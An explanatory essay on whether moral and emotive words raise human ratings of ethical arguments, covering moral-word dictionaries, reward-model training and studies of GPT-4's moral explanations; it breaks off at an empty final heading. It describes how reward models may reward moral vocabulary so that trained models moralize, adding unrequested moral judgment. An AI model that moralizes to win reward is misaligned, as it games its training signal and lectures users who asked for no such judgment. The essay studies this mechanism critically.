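# Moral vocabulary as a surface cue in judgments of ethical reasoning

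## Moral words, ratings and reward models

Ethical arguments are full of words that express a moral evaluation or name a moral consideration, such as "wrong", "cruel", "dignity" and "rights". These words are an argument's moral vocabulary. An argument often needs them, since nobody can argue that an act violates someone's rights without mentioning rights. But a writer can also add moral words that don't support the conclusion, and readers may still think better of the text. Wording is a surface cue when it changes a reader's opinion of an argument without changing the argument.

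Surface cues in ethical writing matter for artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's ratings of answers. When people compare two answers to an ethical question, they may tend to prefer the one with more moral and emotional words, even when its reasons are no better. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers roughly as the raters would, and this model may learn to give extra points for those words. A language model trained to write answers that score well may then start to moralize, meaning that it uses more moral language than the argument needs or passes moral judgment that nobody asked for.

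The chain depends on a gap between argument quality, which is how well the reasons support the conclusion, and judged quality, which is the score or preference that a rater gives. If raters always tracked argument quality, extra moral words would not raise their ratings, and the first step of the chain would fail. A later step could also fail, for example if raters' preference for moral words were too slight to matter next to stronger preferences, such as a taste for clear or thorough answers. A model could also moralize for reasons unrelated to ratings, perhaps because its developers instructed it to warn people about harm. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and most of that evidence depends on some way of measuring moral language.

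### Counting moral words

Researchers usually measure it by counting. They take a fixed list of moral words, count how many words of a text are on the list, and divide by the length of the text. The result is a density:

density = 100 × listed words / all words

If 6 words in a 200-word answer are on the list of moral words, the answer has a density of 3 per hundred. Dividing by length matters because longer texts tend to contain more matches. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, tested three moral dictionaries and found that the raw number of matches rose with text length, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.98. The strong correlations disappeared once they divided by length.

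The best-known lists come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral intuitions into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the first Moral Foundations Dictionary in 2009. According to Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, six researchers listed associations, synonyms and antonyms for each foundation, then removed words that were only distantly related to it or whose main meaning was not moral, such as "just". The dictionary also had a set of words for morality in general, including "good", "bad", "evil" and wrong*, where the asterisk means that any word beginning with those letters counts.

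Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released version 2.0 in 2019. It has ten lists, a virtue list and a vice list for each foundation. The lists average about 210 words each, up from about 32 in the first version, according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024). Frimer and colleagues extended their own lists by searching a word embedding, which places words with similar uses close together. The sample words below come from *Secret Keepers* (2024), which used the dictionary to study how language models change people's writing.

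| Foundation | Virtue list | Vice list |
|---|---|---|
| Care | compassion, generosity, pity | harm, threatens, injured |
| Fairness | fairness, justice, equality | cheat, unjust, unequal |
| Loyalty | loyalty, allegiance, follower | disloyal, treason, enemy |
| Authority | respect, obey, honor | disrespect, disobey, chaos |
| Sanctity | sacred, wholesome, divine | sin, defiled, contaminate |

Frimer and colleagues also tested the lists on essays of about 100 words by more than 1,000 people from 58 countries, each on one of the ten topics, according to software company Provalis Research's page *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*. The researchers compared the density of words from the list matching each essay's topic with the densities for the other lists, and the new dictionary did better on average than the old one. This is decent evidence that the dictionary can detect a text's topic, but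 much weaker evidence that it can detect moralizing, because an essay on cruelty should contain words for cruelty whether or not it moralizes.

The density of moral words in a text is also hard to interpret without knowing which word list was used. In a worked example from the text-analysis software quanteda, the dictionary's ten categories together match between 3.95 and 5.44 words per hundred in the first six US inaugural addresses. George Washington's second address, which is only 147 words long by the program's count, has the highest density. All of its matches are loyalty and authority words, with none for care or fairness. Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, counted only the care and fairness words of the first dictionary and found 0.25 per hundred in the Old Testament and 0.89 in the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development.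 Few readers would take this difference as a measure of how moral the two texts are.

Affect-laden words, such as "heartbreaking", express feeling or tend to arouse it, and need their own lists. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) is a popular program that counts words in emotional and psychological categories. Sentiment lexicons record whether a word is positive or negative, sometimes on a scale. *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* (Mohammad, 2025) describes lexicons from the National Research Council Canada, including one for emotions, one for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal and dominance, and one for warmth. Affect-laden vocabulary overlaps a lot with moral vocabulary. "Cruel" condemns and also upsets, so a study that counts only moral words can't show whether its raters responded to the morality or to the feeling.

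### One robbery, counted five ways

A pair of moral explanations from *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trouble with lists. In the study, US adults compared students' explanations with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time, and mostly rated GPT-4's higher. The pair concerns a man who holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student writes that the act is wrong because the man "hurt an innocent man", that his intentions were wrong from the beginning, and that he robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 also calls the act wrong, and describes force and intimidation, "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy", and a cycle of addiction and harm.

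By a hand count, the student's 46 words include 5 moral ones: "wrong" twice, "hurt", "innocent" and "robbed". GPT-4's 58 words include 7: "wrong", "threaten", "violation", "right", "safety", "stolen" and "harm". The densities are nearly equal, at 10.9 and 12.1 moral words per 100. But someone could reasonably count "intimidation" and "autonomy" too, which would raise GPT-4's figure to 15.5.

Using a published list means that the person counting moral words doesn't choose which ones qualify. *MoVa* (2025), a work on classifying moral values in text, includes a short consensus lexicon with just under a hundred entries under the five foundations. The lexicon contains "hurt" and "harm" but not "wrong", "innocent", "violation" or "right". Each passage has exactly one match, so the student's, which is shorter, has slightly more matches per word.

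The result also depends on the matching rule. The *MoVa* lexicon contains "safe", so GPT-4's "safety" counts if entries are treated as stems but not if they must match exactly. Counting "safety" is enough to put GPT-4 ahead. With exact matching and "wrong*" added from the first Moral Foundations Dictionary, the student is ahead again, by nearly two to one.

| Word list | Student: matches (density) | GPT-4: matches (density) |
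|---|---|---|
| Hand count | 5 (10.9) | 7 (12.1) |
| Hand count with "intimidation" and "autonomy" | 5 (10.9) | 9 (15.5) |
| *MoVa* lexicon, exact matches | 1 (2.2) | 1 (1.7) |
| *MoVa* lexicon, entries as stems | 1 (2.2) | 2 (3.4) |
| *MoVa* lexicon, exact matches, plus wrong* | 3 (6.5) | 2 (3.4) |

Text length is part of the problem. In a text of about fifty words, one match changes the density by around two points, so densities for texts this short are informative only when a researcher averages over many of them. But averaging won't correct the bias from a word list that systematically leaves out the words one side prefers.

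The passages differ much more clearly in how abstract they are. The student mostly writes about people and events, saying that someone hurt a man, pulled the trigger or didn't, or took money. GPT-4 describes the same events with nouns such as "violation", "autonomy" and "consequences". By a hand count, the student's passage has 5 abstract nouns (10.9 per hundred words) and GPT-4's has 14 (24.1). Deciding which nouns are abstract is a judgment call as well, but better tools exist for it. Ramezani and colleagues used a database of 40,000 words that English speakers had rated from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete). A researcher could average those ratings over each passage.

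A preference for abstract writing could plausibly explain any link between moral words and high marks. Ramezani and colleagues found that English words tend to move from concrete to abstract meanings as they become moral ones. "Discrimination", for example, once commonly meant telling objects apart. If moral words tend to be abstract, a rater who likes a formal, abstract style may appear to like moral words. GPT-4's passage also gives reasons that the student's lacks, such as the appeal to a right, so a preference for it can't be attributed to vocabulary alone.

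### What word lists miss

Counting words does not capture what a sentence means. "There is nothing wrong or cruel about eating with your fingers" contains two moral words, but it denies that anything is wrong or cruel. An answer that reports what critics call "unjust" gets the same score as one that itself calls something unjust. The sarcastic "How noble of him to rob a stranger" would count as praise. In "turn right at the church", a list that includes "right" will count the direction as a moral word, and the *MoVa* lexicon will count "church", which it files under sanctity. In the robbery pair, the student writes that the man robbed someone "just to feed his addiction", and any list that still contained "just" would score the phrase as an appeal to justice.

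The opposite error, assuming that a text with a low density of moral words has little moral content, is at least as awkward. "He watched her drown because he didn't want to get his shoes wet" describes a serious moral wrong, but hardly any of its words would appear in a moral dictionary.

Nguyen and colleagues describe other problems in the dictionaries. Version 2.0 includes "desecrate" and its inflected forms, but it has "deify" without "deified". It also includes "bully" without separating the verb from the old-fashioned adjective meaning excellent. In Reddit posts about family conflicts, its most frequent matches included "father", which it assigns to authority, and "mother", which it assigns to care, so it can count a post as having moral content just because the post mentions a parent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) uses even broader lists, with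 "winner", "wealthy" and "employer" in its word clusters for fairness.

The dictionaries also overlap surprisingly little. Nguyen and colleagues count 281 words shared by the first version and version 2.0, which is 47.5 percent of the first and 13.8 percent of the second. A third dictionary, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, is meant to fix two weaknesses that the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* attributes to the original list: a small group of experts chose the words, and each word is either in a category or out of it. The extended version instead draws its words from passages that ordinary annotators highlighted in news articles, and gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 for each foundation. Almost nine in ten of its roughly 3,200 words appear in neither of the other two dictionaries. Its raw matches had the 0.98 correlation with text length,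 which suggests that counting them is fairly close to counting words in general.

Trained classifiers avoid some of this. They are models that learn from texts people have labeled, so they can use the whole sentence. Nguyen and colleagues trained one, Mformer, on 87,135 labeled examples from Twitter, news articles and Reddit. They scored it by how reliably it ranked texts that express a given foundation above texts that don't. It beat existing methods by 4 to 12 percent on the kinds of text it was trained on, and by up to 17 percent on four other datasets.

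Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, compared four tools on 80,700 texts to which people had assigned at least one foundation. The classifier ME2-BERT matched the human labels on 10,490 texts, only about 13 percent, while MoralStrength, a tool based on a word list, matched them on 1,199. Classifiers estimate whether a text expresses care or fairness, not how many moral words it uses, so a plain argument about fairness should score high without any moralizing. Counting remains useful for the narrower question of whether extra moral words raise ratings, provided that the researcher names the list and checks whether the result holds with a different one.

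### Preference pairs and reward models

The ratings enter training as preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a record of which one the rater preferred. To build a reward model, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, developers usually start from an existing language model and train it further on such preferences. One of the datasets that they used has about 77,000. The finished reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. (Christian and colleagues also ran the words of the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 through ten reward models, to compare the scores.)

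Raters don't supply that number, only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so equal rewards give a probability of one half, and adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. During training, the developers adjust the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that raters made.

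Suppose that answers A and B make the same argument, but A has more moral words. If A has a reward of 2.0 and B has a reward of 1.6, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 0.60, that a rater prefers A. Conversely, if raters choose the version with more moral words 60 times out of 100 across many such pairs, the best-fitting reward model will put a gap of about 0.4 between the versions. A preference pair doesn't record whether the rater chose an answer for its reasoning or its wording, so a rater's weakness for moral words enters the training data in the same form as a sound judgment about the argument.

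The reward then guides the language model's training. In the idealized form that Christian and colleagues give, training multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. β sets how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model. With β at 1, the gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1.5. With β at 5, it multiplies them by about 7.4, so a 60–40 lean among raters can become a much stronger lean in the model's answers.

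## When a moral word is part of the argument

A rater who prefers the answer with more moral words makes a mistake only if the extra words add nothing to the argument. Measuring how moral vocabulary affects ratings therefore requires a way to tell whether two differently worded texts make the same argument.

### Argument quality and surface cues

The quality of an argument depends on whether its premises are believable and relevant to the conclusion, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether the argument covers the considerations that matter to the question. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) divide moral reasoning similarly in *Discerning What Matters*, where they ask people and language models to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why each one matters, combine them into a judgment, and name any missing information that could change it.

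None of this requires a particular verdict, since two people can argue well for opposite views on euthanasia. Researchers who study language models often test verdicts without examining the reasoning behind them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that test models' moral abilities. Researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard in 52 of them, although reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. They asked the models to justify their verdicts in only 33.

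In the lecture slides *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, Wachsmuth distinguishes an argument's quality in theory, such as its cogency, from its quality in practice, which is its effect on people. Ratings measure quality in practice, and developers who train on them hope that it tracks quality in theory.

Since a surface cue changes judged quality while the argument stays the same, no word is a surface cue in itself. Whether it acts as one depends on what it contributes to the text around it, and on whether raters respond to it. The effect of moral wording is a difference between two versions of one argument:

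effect = average of [rating(argument, moral wording) − rating(same argument, plain wording)]

The effect is the average difference in score across many arguments and raters. Suppose the moral versions of four arguments score 7, 6, 8 and 5 out of 10, and the plain versions score 6, 6, 7 and 5. The differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the effect is half a point. The effect could also be negative. In *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, a review of a book on the subject, Curtis (2014) complains that writers on argument assume emotive language is powerful, when it might do very little or even alienate the audience. An average of zero could hide two groups of raters, one that likes moral language and one that dislikes it.

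Comparing versions of the same argument is essential because, in an ordinary collection of answers, the writers who use the most moral words may also have thought hardest about the ethics. Their higher ratings would then be deserved.

### Why an ethical conclusion needs a moral premise

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality suddenly switch from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. Philosophers have turned this remark into Hume's law, which says that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what ought to be. If the law is right, an ethical argument needs at least one normative premise, and a writer can hardly state one without a word like "ought", "wrong" or "right".

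Hume's law is controversial. In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), Gillian Russell lists authors who have defended some form of it and authors who have rejected some form of it, and Elizabeth Anscombe and Arthur Prior are on both lists. Prior's best-known objection starts from the premise that the English commonly drink tea. It follows that either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because an "either/or" statement is true whenever one half of it is. So a conclusion containing "ought" seems to follow from a purely factual premise.

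In *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Russell's book of that name, Pigden (2025) gives his own answer to Prior, which is that the moral half of Prior's conclusion contributes nothing to the inference. The inference is exactly as good if that half is replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Pigden proved that whenever a moral term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, any other expression of the same type can replace it without making the argument invalid.

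"Ought implies can" is a more practical exception. If a lifeguard was unconscious and couldn't save a swimmer, it seems to follow, without any moral premise, that "he ought to have saved her" is false. Russell's version of the law allows for this. She treats a sentence as normative if changing which possible worlds count as ideal can change whether it is true. Descriptive premises can entail such a sentence only if, whenever they are true, the sentence stays true under every choice of ideal worlds. If saving the swimmer was impossible, the lifeguard saves her in no possible world, so he doesn't save her in the ideal ones, whichever those are.

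Exceptions like these are rare in everyday ethical advice. Most answers that end with "you should" or "that was wrong" depend on a normative premise, whether or not the writer states it.

### One argument in three versions

Here is a short ethical argument in three versions, with moral words counted by hand.

| Version | Text | Moral words per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The landlord knew that a gas leak put his tenant in serious danger, and he could easily have warned her. Anyone who knows that another person is in serious danger, and can easily warn them, ought to do so. So the landlord ought to have warned her. | 4.3 |
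| Moralized | The heartless landlord knew that a gas leak put his innocent tenant in serious danger, and he could easily have warned her. Anyone who knows that another person is in serious danger, and can easily warn them, ought to do so. So this wicked landlord ought to have warned her. | 10.0 |
| Stripped | The landlord knew that a gas leak put his tenant in serious danger, and he could easily have warned her. So the landlord ought to have warned her. | 3.6 |

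A substitution test shows which moral words the argument depends on. The test is to replace one moral word with an unrelated word of the same grammatical type, leave the rest alone, and check whether the conclusion is still as well supported. If "heartless" becomes "elderly", "innocent" becomes "left-handed" and "wicked" becomes "bald", the argument still supports the conclusion that the landlord ought to have warned his tenant. But if "ought to do so" in the second sentence becomes "tends to do so", the conclusion no longer follows, because the fact that people tend to warn each other doesn't show that the landlord ought to have done it.

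The test works differently on the stripped version, where "ought" appears only in the conclusion. By Pigden's result, if the argument were valid as written, it would stay valid with any other expression in place of "ought". Using "claims" gives "So the landlord claims to have warned her", which clearly doesn't follow, so the original conclusion doesn't follow either. Most readers won't notice, because they supply the missing premise themselves.

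The stripped version would therefore be the wrong baseline for the formula. A rater who scores the moralized version higher than the stripped one may be rewarding a complete argument. The density of moral words doesn't help identify the complete argument, since it is nearly the same in the plain and stripped versions. A reward model with a flat penalty for moral words would also penalize the plain version for stating its premise.

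### Emotive meaning

A moral word that isn't part of the argument can still affect readers. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson defined a word's emotive meaning as its tendency, built up through the history of its use, to produce feelings in people. In his example, a man refers to Miss Jones, aged 59, as an "old maid" instead of an "elderly spinster". Stevenson held that the two phrases differ only in emotive meaning, yet Miss Jones will hear contempt in the first even if the man meant none.

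Stevenson didn't regard this sort of influence as a defect. He thought that the main use of ethical statements is to change people's attitudes, and that moving speech is sometimes the only way to reach moral agreement. If he was right, a reader who warms to moral words is responding as speakers intend. But he also thought that reasons matter far more in settling disagreements than the pull of the ethical word itself. A rater who has agreed to judge the reasoning has a narrower job than a reader and should score the reasons, even if the moral words serve other purposes.

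Emotive meaning can also disguise a change in the argument. Stevenson described one way this happens, the persuasive definition, in which the speaker gives an emotive word a new descriptive meaning and relies on the old feelings to carry over. Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, give the example of redefining "culture" as originality, so that an illiterate but creative person counts as cultured. The word is still a compliment, although it no longer refers to the learning that made it one. Stevenson compared this persistence to inertia, as Curtis explains.

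A persuasive definition adds a premise that an opponent can dispute, so it isn't a surface cue. Macagno and Walton's earlier paper, *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions* (2008), disagrees with Stevenson about why such definitions persuade. It holds that the definition contains an implicit argument from values, which the audience may accept without noticing it. On either account, an answer that swaps one definition of "culture" for another has changed its argument, and a rater should assess the new definition like any other premise.

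### Words that describe and judge at once

"Wicked" was easy to drop from the landlord argument because it conveys little beyond condemnation. Philosophers call words like "good", "bad" and "wrong" thin. Thick terms, such as "cruel", "generous" and "betray", describe as well as judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that a bad act is selfish only if the person put herself ahead of others to some degree. A researcher who deletes "selfish" may also delete that description.

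Philosophers disagree about whether a neutral phrase could keep the description in a thick term like "rude" and leave out the judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* traces the dispute to Philippa Foot, who argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offense by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If she was right, an evaluation follows from a description, contrary to Hume's law. R. M. Hare replied that people who reject an evaluation can switch to a neutral term for the same thing. Someone who sees nothing bad about sexual display can call a show "explicit" where others call it "lewd". Hare admitted that neutral equivalents for thick terms rarely exist, but he thought they were always possible.

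John McDowell doubted that a neutral description could cover everything a word like "chaste" applies to. If one did, an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought she plainly couldn't, and concluded that there is no such description.

Margaret Little made a similar point about "cruel". Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party, but a painful spinal tap isn't. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives a good reply. Perhaps nobody can say what all pains have in common without using the word "pain", and "pain" needn't be evaluative. So the lack of a neutral paraphrase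 doesn't prove that a value judgment unites the cases.

This dispute hardly matters for rating studies. Even if Hare was right that a neutral equivalent of "cruel" is possible in principle, a researcher today will struggle to find one, and the substitute will probably lose some information.

Experiments with ordinary speakers suggest that the problem is worse for words of blame. Researchers use a cancellability test, described in The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, to see whether a statement sounds contradictory when the speaker explicitly takes back part of what it conveys. An example is "What he did was cruel, but I don't mean that as a criticism." Willemsen and Reuter, in *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts* (2020), found that speakers can cancel the evaluation in positive thick terms but not in negative ones. They attributed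 the difference to social norms about evaluative language. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, added that speakers can use positive terms either to praise or to stay fairly neutral. A plain version of an argument might therefore be able to keep "friendly", but "cruel" will probably still convey condemnation, even with a disclaimer.

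### When an emotive word stands for several steps

A single word can also stand for several steps of reasoning. Macagno and Walton analyze the argument "Bob is a traitor. He betrayed his friends' trust." The second sentence justifies the word "traitor" by its ordinary definition. The audience can then infer that Bob is bad, because traitors are, and that nobody should trust him, because people who trust traitors risk betrayal. If the writer instead wrote "Bob told his friends' secrets," readers would have to work out those steps themselves.

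Macagno and Walton conclude that emotive words are often reasonable and even necessary in arguments about values, as long as people can challenge them. It is a fallacy to use such words to block questions or to hide the need for questions. A prosecutor who calls the defendant "this criminal" before a conviction assumes what the trial is supposed to settle.

Curtis, reviewing a later book by the same two authors, is less generous. In standard logic, emotive wording doesn't affect whether an argument is valid, so persuasion that works through the wording looks to him like an ordinary fallacy of irrelevance. He finds more promise in Jeremy Bentham's idea of "question-begging epithets", words that imply an unproven claim of praise or blame. But he adds that they beg the question only when people use them in place of reasons they should give.

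The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to. Both would accept "traitor" from someone who goes on to describe the betrayal, and both would object if nothing followed. This suggests supplementing the substitution test by checking whether the text contains an answer to a reader who challenges the word. The moralized landlord argument gives some support for "heartless", since the man knew of the danger and could easily have given a warning, but none for "innocent".

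### Four hard cases

Suppose an answer about a zoo describes a keeper's treatment of an elephant only as "cruel". Readers learn from the word that the animal suffered, and that the keeper didn't care or perhaps enjoyed it. They would learn much less from "bad", so a rater who prefers "cruel" is rewarding information. If the answer has already explained that the keeper beat a chained elephant for fun, "cruel" adds little beyond the verdict, and a rater who gives a higher score for it seems to be responding to the wording.

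"Autonomy" can work the same way. A doctor wonders whether to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient to spare him distress. A writer argues against it because the patient will find out anyway and be even more upset. If the writer adds that hiding it would violate the patient's autonomy, an opponent has a separate point to answer, which is that the patient may want to decide for himself how to spend his last months. But if the writer had already discussed that wish, calling it "autonomy" would mostly give the point a more impressive name.

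Solemn language can also make a bad inference harder to notice. One example is the argument "Torture is a grave violation of human dignity. Keeping prisoners in overcrowded cells is a grave violation of human dignity. So keeping prisoners in overcrowded cells is torture." The conclusion doesn't follow, though both premises are plausible and a reader who cares about prisoners may find it appealing. The flaw is easier to see when the moral phrase in both premises is replaced with "something that costs the state money". Torture and overcrowded cells both cost money, but that doesn't make one of them the other.

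The opposite case is a valid argument in flat, administrative language: "The clinic may share a patient's records only with consent or to prevent serious harm. It shared one patient's records without her consent, and there was no harm to prevent. So it should not have shared them." An opponent could dispute the first premise, but the conclusion follows from the premises. A rater who scores the torture argument above this one on reasoning has made a clear mistake, though not necessarily because of the moral words. The topics also differ, and some raters may feel more strongly about prisons than about medical records. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher would need a solemn and a flat version of each argument. Comparing the four scores would also show whether moral wording helps bad arguments more than good ones.

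### Other reasons for a higher score

An argument with moral words is usually also longer. The moralized landlord argument is three words longer than the plain one, and in real answers the gap can be much larger. Raters may like longer answers because they look thorough. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, Wachsmuth and Werner (2020) trained programs to predict 15 aspects of argument quality from text alone, but a length bias in their data kept them from fully trusting the results. One remedy is to pad the plain version with neutral words, so that raters compare a "heartless" landlord with an "elderly" one.

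Fluency is harder to control. If a language model rewrites a clumsy paragraph to add moral words, it will probably smooth out the sentences as well, and raters may prefer the result for that reason alone. The model should also rewrite the plain version, without adding moral words.

Raters' agreement with the verdict may be the most troublesome of these factors, because moral words usually push toward a verdict. A rater who already blames the landlord may enjoy seeing the word "wicked", while one who thinks the tenant should have checked the boiler may find it unfair. If most raters blame the landlord, the moralized version gets a higher average score because they like hearing their own opinion stated more forcefully. Asking raters for their own verdict beforehand helps, as does testing arguments on both sides of a question.

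Flattery of the user can also use moral words. "It shows real integrity that you're asking this" praises the user, and a rater might like it just as much if it said "intelligence" instead of "integrity". A study of moral wording should exclude such sentences or test them separately.

Moral framing aimed at an audience's values usually changes the reasons as well as the words. A writer who wants people to recycle might appeal to the harm that waste does to others, or might tell a patriotic audience that keeping the country clean is a matter of loyalty. These are different arguments, and a reader could accept one and reject the other. If patriots score the patriotic version higher, that shows which reasons they find convincing, not that moral words in general sway them.

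### Can the wording change while the argument stays the same?

A skeptic could say that the formula requires something nobody can produce. Stevenson himself held that no two words have quite the same emotive meaning, and removing a thick term also removes some of the description it carries. Even "innocent", which the landlord argument didn't need, makes a small claim about the tenant.

The plain version can also influence the reader. Macagno and Walton repeat an example in which someone describes the felling of a tree in four ways. In one, the tree is murdered. In another, a cylindrical organic object rotates from vertical to horizontal, which is unemotional but leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. They also discuss George Orwell's complaint about officials who called the bombing of defenseless villages "pacification". If the baseline were written in that style, the moral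 version would rightly look better, because it would be more honest about what happened.

Careful rewriting can change an argument's style while keeping its content nearly the same. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to rephrase arguments to add or remove emotion while conveying the same information. Three crowdworkers rated how similar the content was in each of 50 pairs. The average was 4.5 out of 5, where 5 meant identical content in a different style and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in detail.

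So it may be impossible to test the strict claim that raters reward moral words when nothing else has changed. Researchers can test a weaker claim, that raters give a higher score to the version with more moral words even when independent readers judge that both versions give the same reasons. The gap in scores would have to be larger than the remaining differences in content can explain. Researchers can estimate the effect of those differences by making neutral changes of similar size, such as calling the landlord elderly, and measuring how far the scores move.

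Comparing the effect of moral words with that of a real improvement also helps. The plain landlord argument includes a premise that the stripped one lacks and that the conclusion depends on. If adding "heartless", "innocent" and "wicked" raised the score as much as adding that premise, it would be hard to attribute the increase to the little information those words contain.

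## Ratings of human and AI answers to moral questions

When people compare moral explanations or advice without knowing the source, they often prefer a language model's answer to a human's. If the model's reasons are no better, its moral vocabulary is an obvious possible explanation. But the studies that found this preference compare whole answers, which usually differ in their reasons as well as their wording, and often in length or verdict too. The more of these other differences researchers remove, the more they can learn about the effect of wording.

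### GPT-4 against the best of 68 students

Aharoni and colleagues, whose study supplied the robbery pair, selected answers in a way that favored the humans. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts broke moral rules, such as shooting a dog, and five broke social conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two trained raters then picked the best student explanation of each act. For GPT-4, the researchers used its first answer to each question.

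They also removed some obvious differences in form. They corrected the grammar on both sides and cut phrases like "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's answers were at first much longer than the students', so they told it to use at most 600 characters. Its answers still averaged 405 characters to the students' 324, a difference of about a dozen words.

After exclusions, 286 US adults compared the ten pairs without knowing that a computer had written one passage in each. When the researchers asked who the writers were, only seven participants suspected a nonhuman source. For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which writer was more morally virtuous and which response they agreed with more. Choosing GPT-4's passage scored −1, choosing the student's scored +1, and stating no preference scored 0, so a participant's total on each question could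 range from −10 to +10.

Averaged over the ten questions, the median total was −1.40, a modest lead for GPT-4. Someone who preferred GPT-4 in five pairs and the student in four, with no preference in the last, would have a total of −1. The researchers report an effect size of r = −0.64, which is large by convention, but this r is a test statistic divided by the square root of the number of participants. It mostly reflects how consistently people leaned toward GPT-4, and a slight lean that nearly everyone shares can produce a large value.

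| Question | Mean total (negative favors GPT-4) |
|---|---|
| More intelligent | −2.96 |
| More rational | −2.40 |
| Agree with more | −2.10 |
| More trustworthy | −1.54 |
| More virtuous | −1.17 |
| Fairer | −1.12 |
| Better person | −1.08 |
| Less emotional | −0.34 |
| Less biased | −0.21 |
| More compassionate | 0.01 |

GPT-4's lead was statistically significant on the top seven questions. The bottom three showed no significant difference after the researchers corrected for running ten tests.

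GPT-4 had its largest leads on the questions about intelligence and rationality. If participants had mainly been rewarding moral words, the largest leads would more likely have been on the questions about moral character. Either a preference for formal, abstract prose or a correct perception that GPT-4 reasoned better would produce this pattern.

GPT-4's smaller leads on virtue and fairness may partly come from a good general impression that raised all its ratings. Consistent with this, participants who favored GPT-4 on one question tended to favor it on the others. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, found a similar link in a survey of 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot about moral dilemmas. Those who thought the chatbot was more intelligent also tended to think it was more moral. The survey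 can't show which impression causes the other, but it makes this explanation plausible.

### Did GPT-4 win by sounding emotional?

Participants didn't rate GPT-4's passages as significantly more emotional or compassionate than the students'. If anything, they rated them as slightly less emotional. This counts against the simplest version of the affect account, in which emotional words move readers, who then give higher marks.

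The passages may still have affected readers emotionally, because participants judged how emotional the passages seemed, which may differ from how the passages made them feel. A phrase like "a violation of the passerby's right to safety" could strengthen a reader's disapproval of the robber while sounding like a legal report. Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. On compassion, their totals had a standard deviation of 2.85 around a mean of almost exactly zero, so many must have found GPT-4 clearly more compassionate and many others clearly less so.

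The median lead was larger for the five pairs about moral transgressions (0.90) than for the five about breaches of convention (0.40). A preference for moral words could explain the difference, since an answer about a robbery is likely to use more of them than an answer about eating in a restaurant with one's fingers. But there is also more to reason about in a robbery, and Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's justifications of the moral cases may have been more impartial and nuanced.

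### Word choice as a clue to the source

In the second half of the study, the researchers told the same participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. About 80 percent of them were right more than half the time. When asked how the human and computer passages seemed to differ, 70 percent ticked "word choice" and 70 percent ticked "response length".

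Participants' explanations do not show that word choice produced the high ratings, because they were describing how the two sources differed, after they had finished rating quality. Someone can recognize GPT-4 by a word like "perpetuates" without thinking any better of the passage for it. Participants also identified GPT-4 slightly more often in the pairs about conventions (73 percent) than in those about moral transgressions (70 percent), but preferred it less in the pairs about conventions. This is slight evidence against an effect of wording on the ratings, since if the wording that helped participants identify GPT-4 had also raised its ratings, we would expect them to prefer it more where they identified it more often.

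Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content are hard to separate, because people use word choice to work out what a passage means. The same difficulty arose with thick terms such as "cruel".

### A published reply

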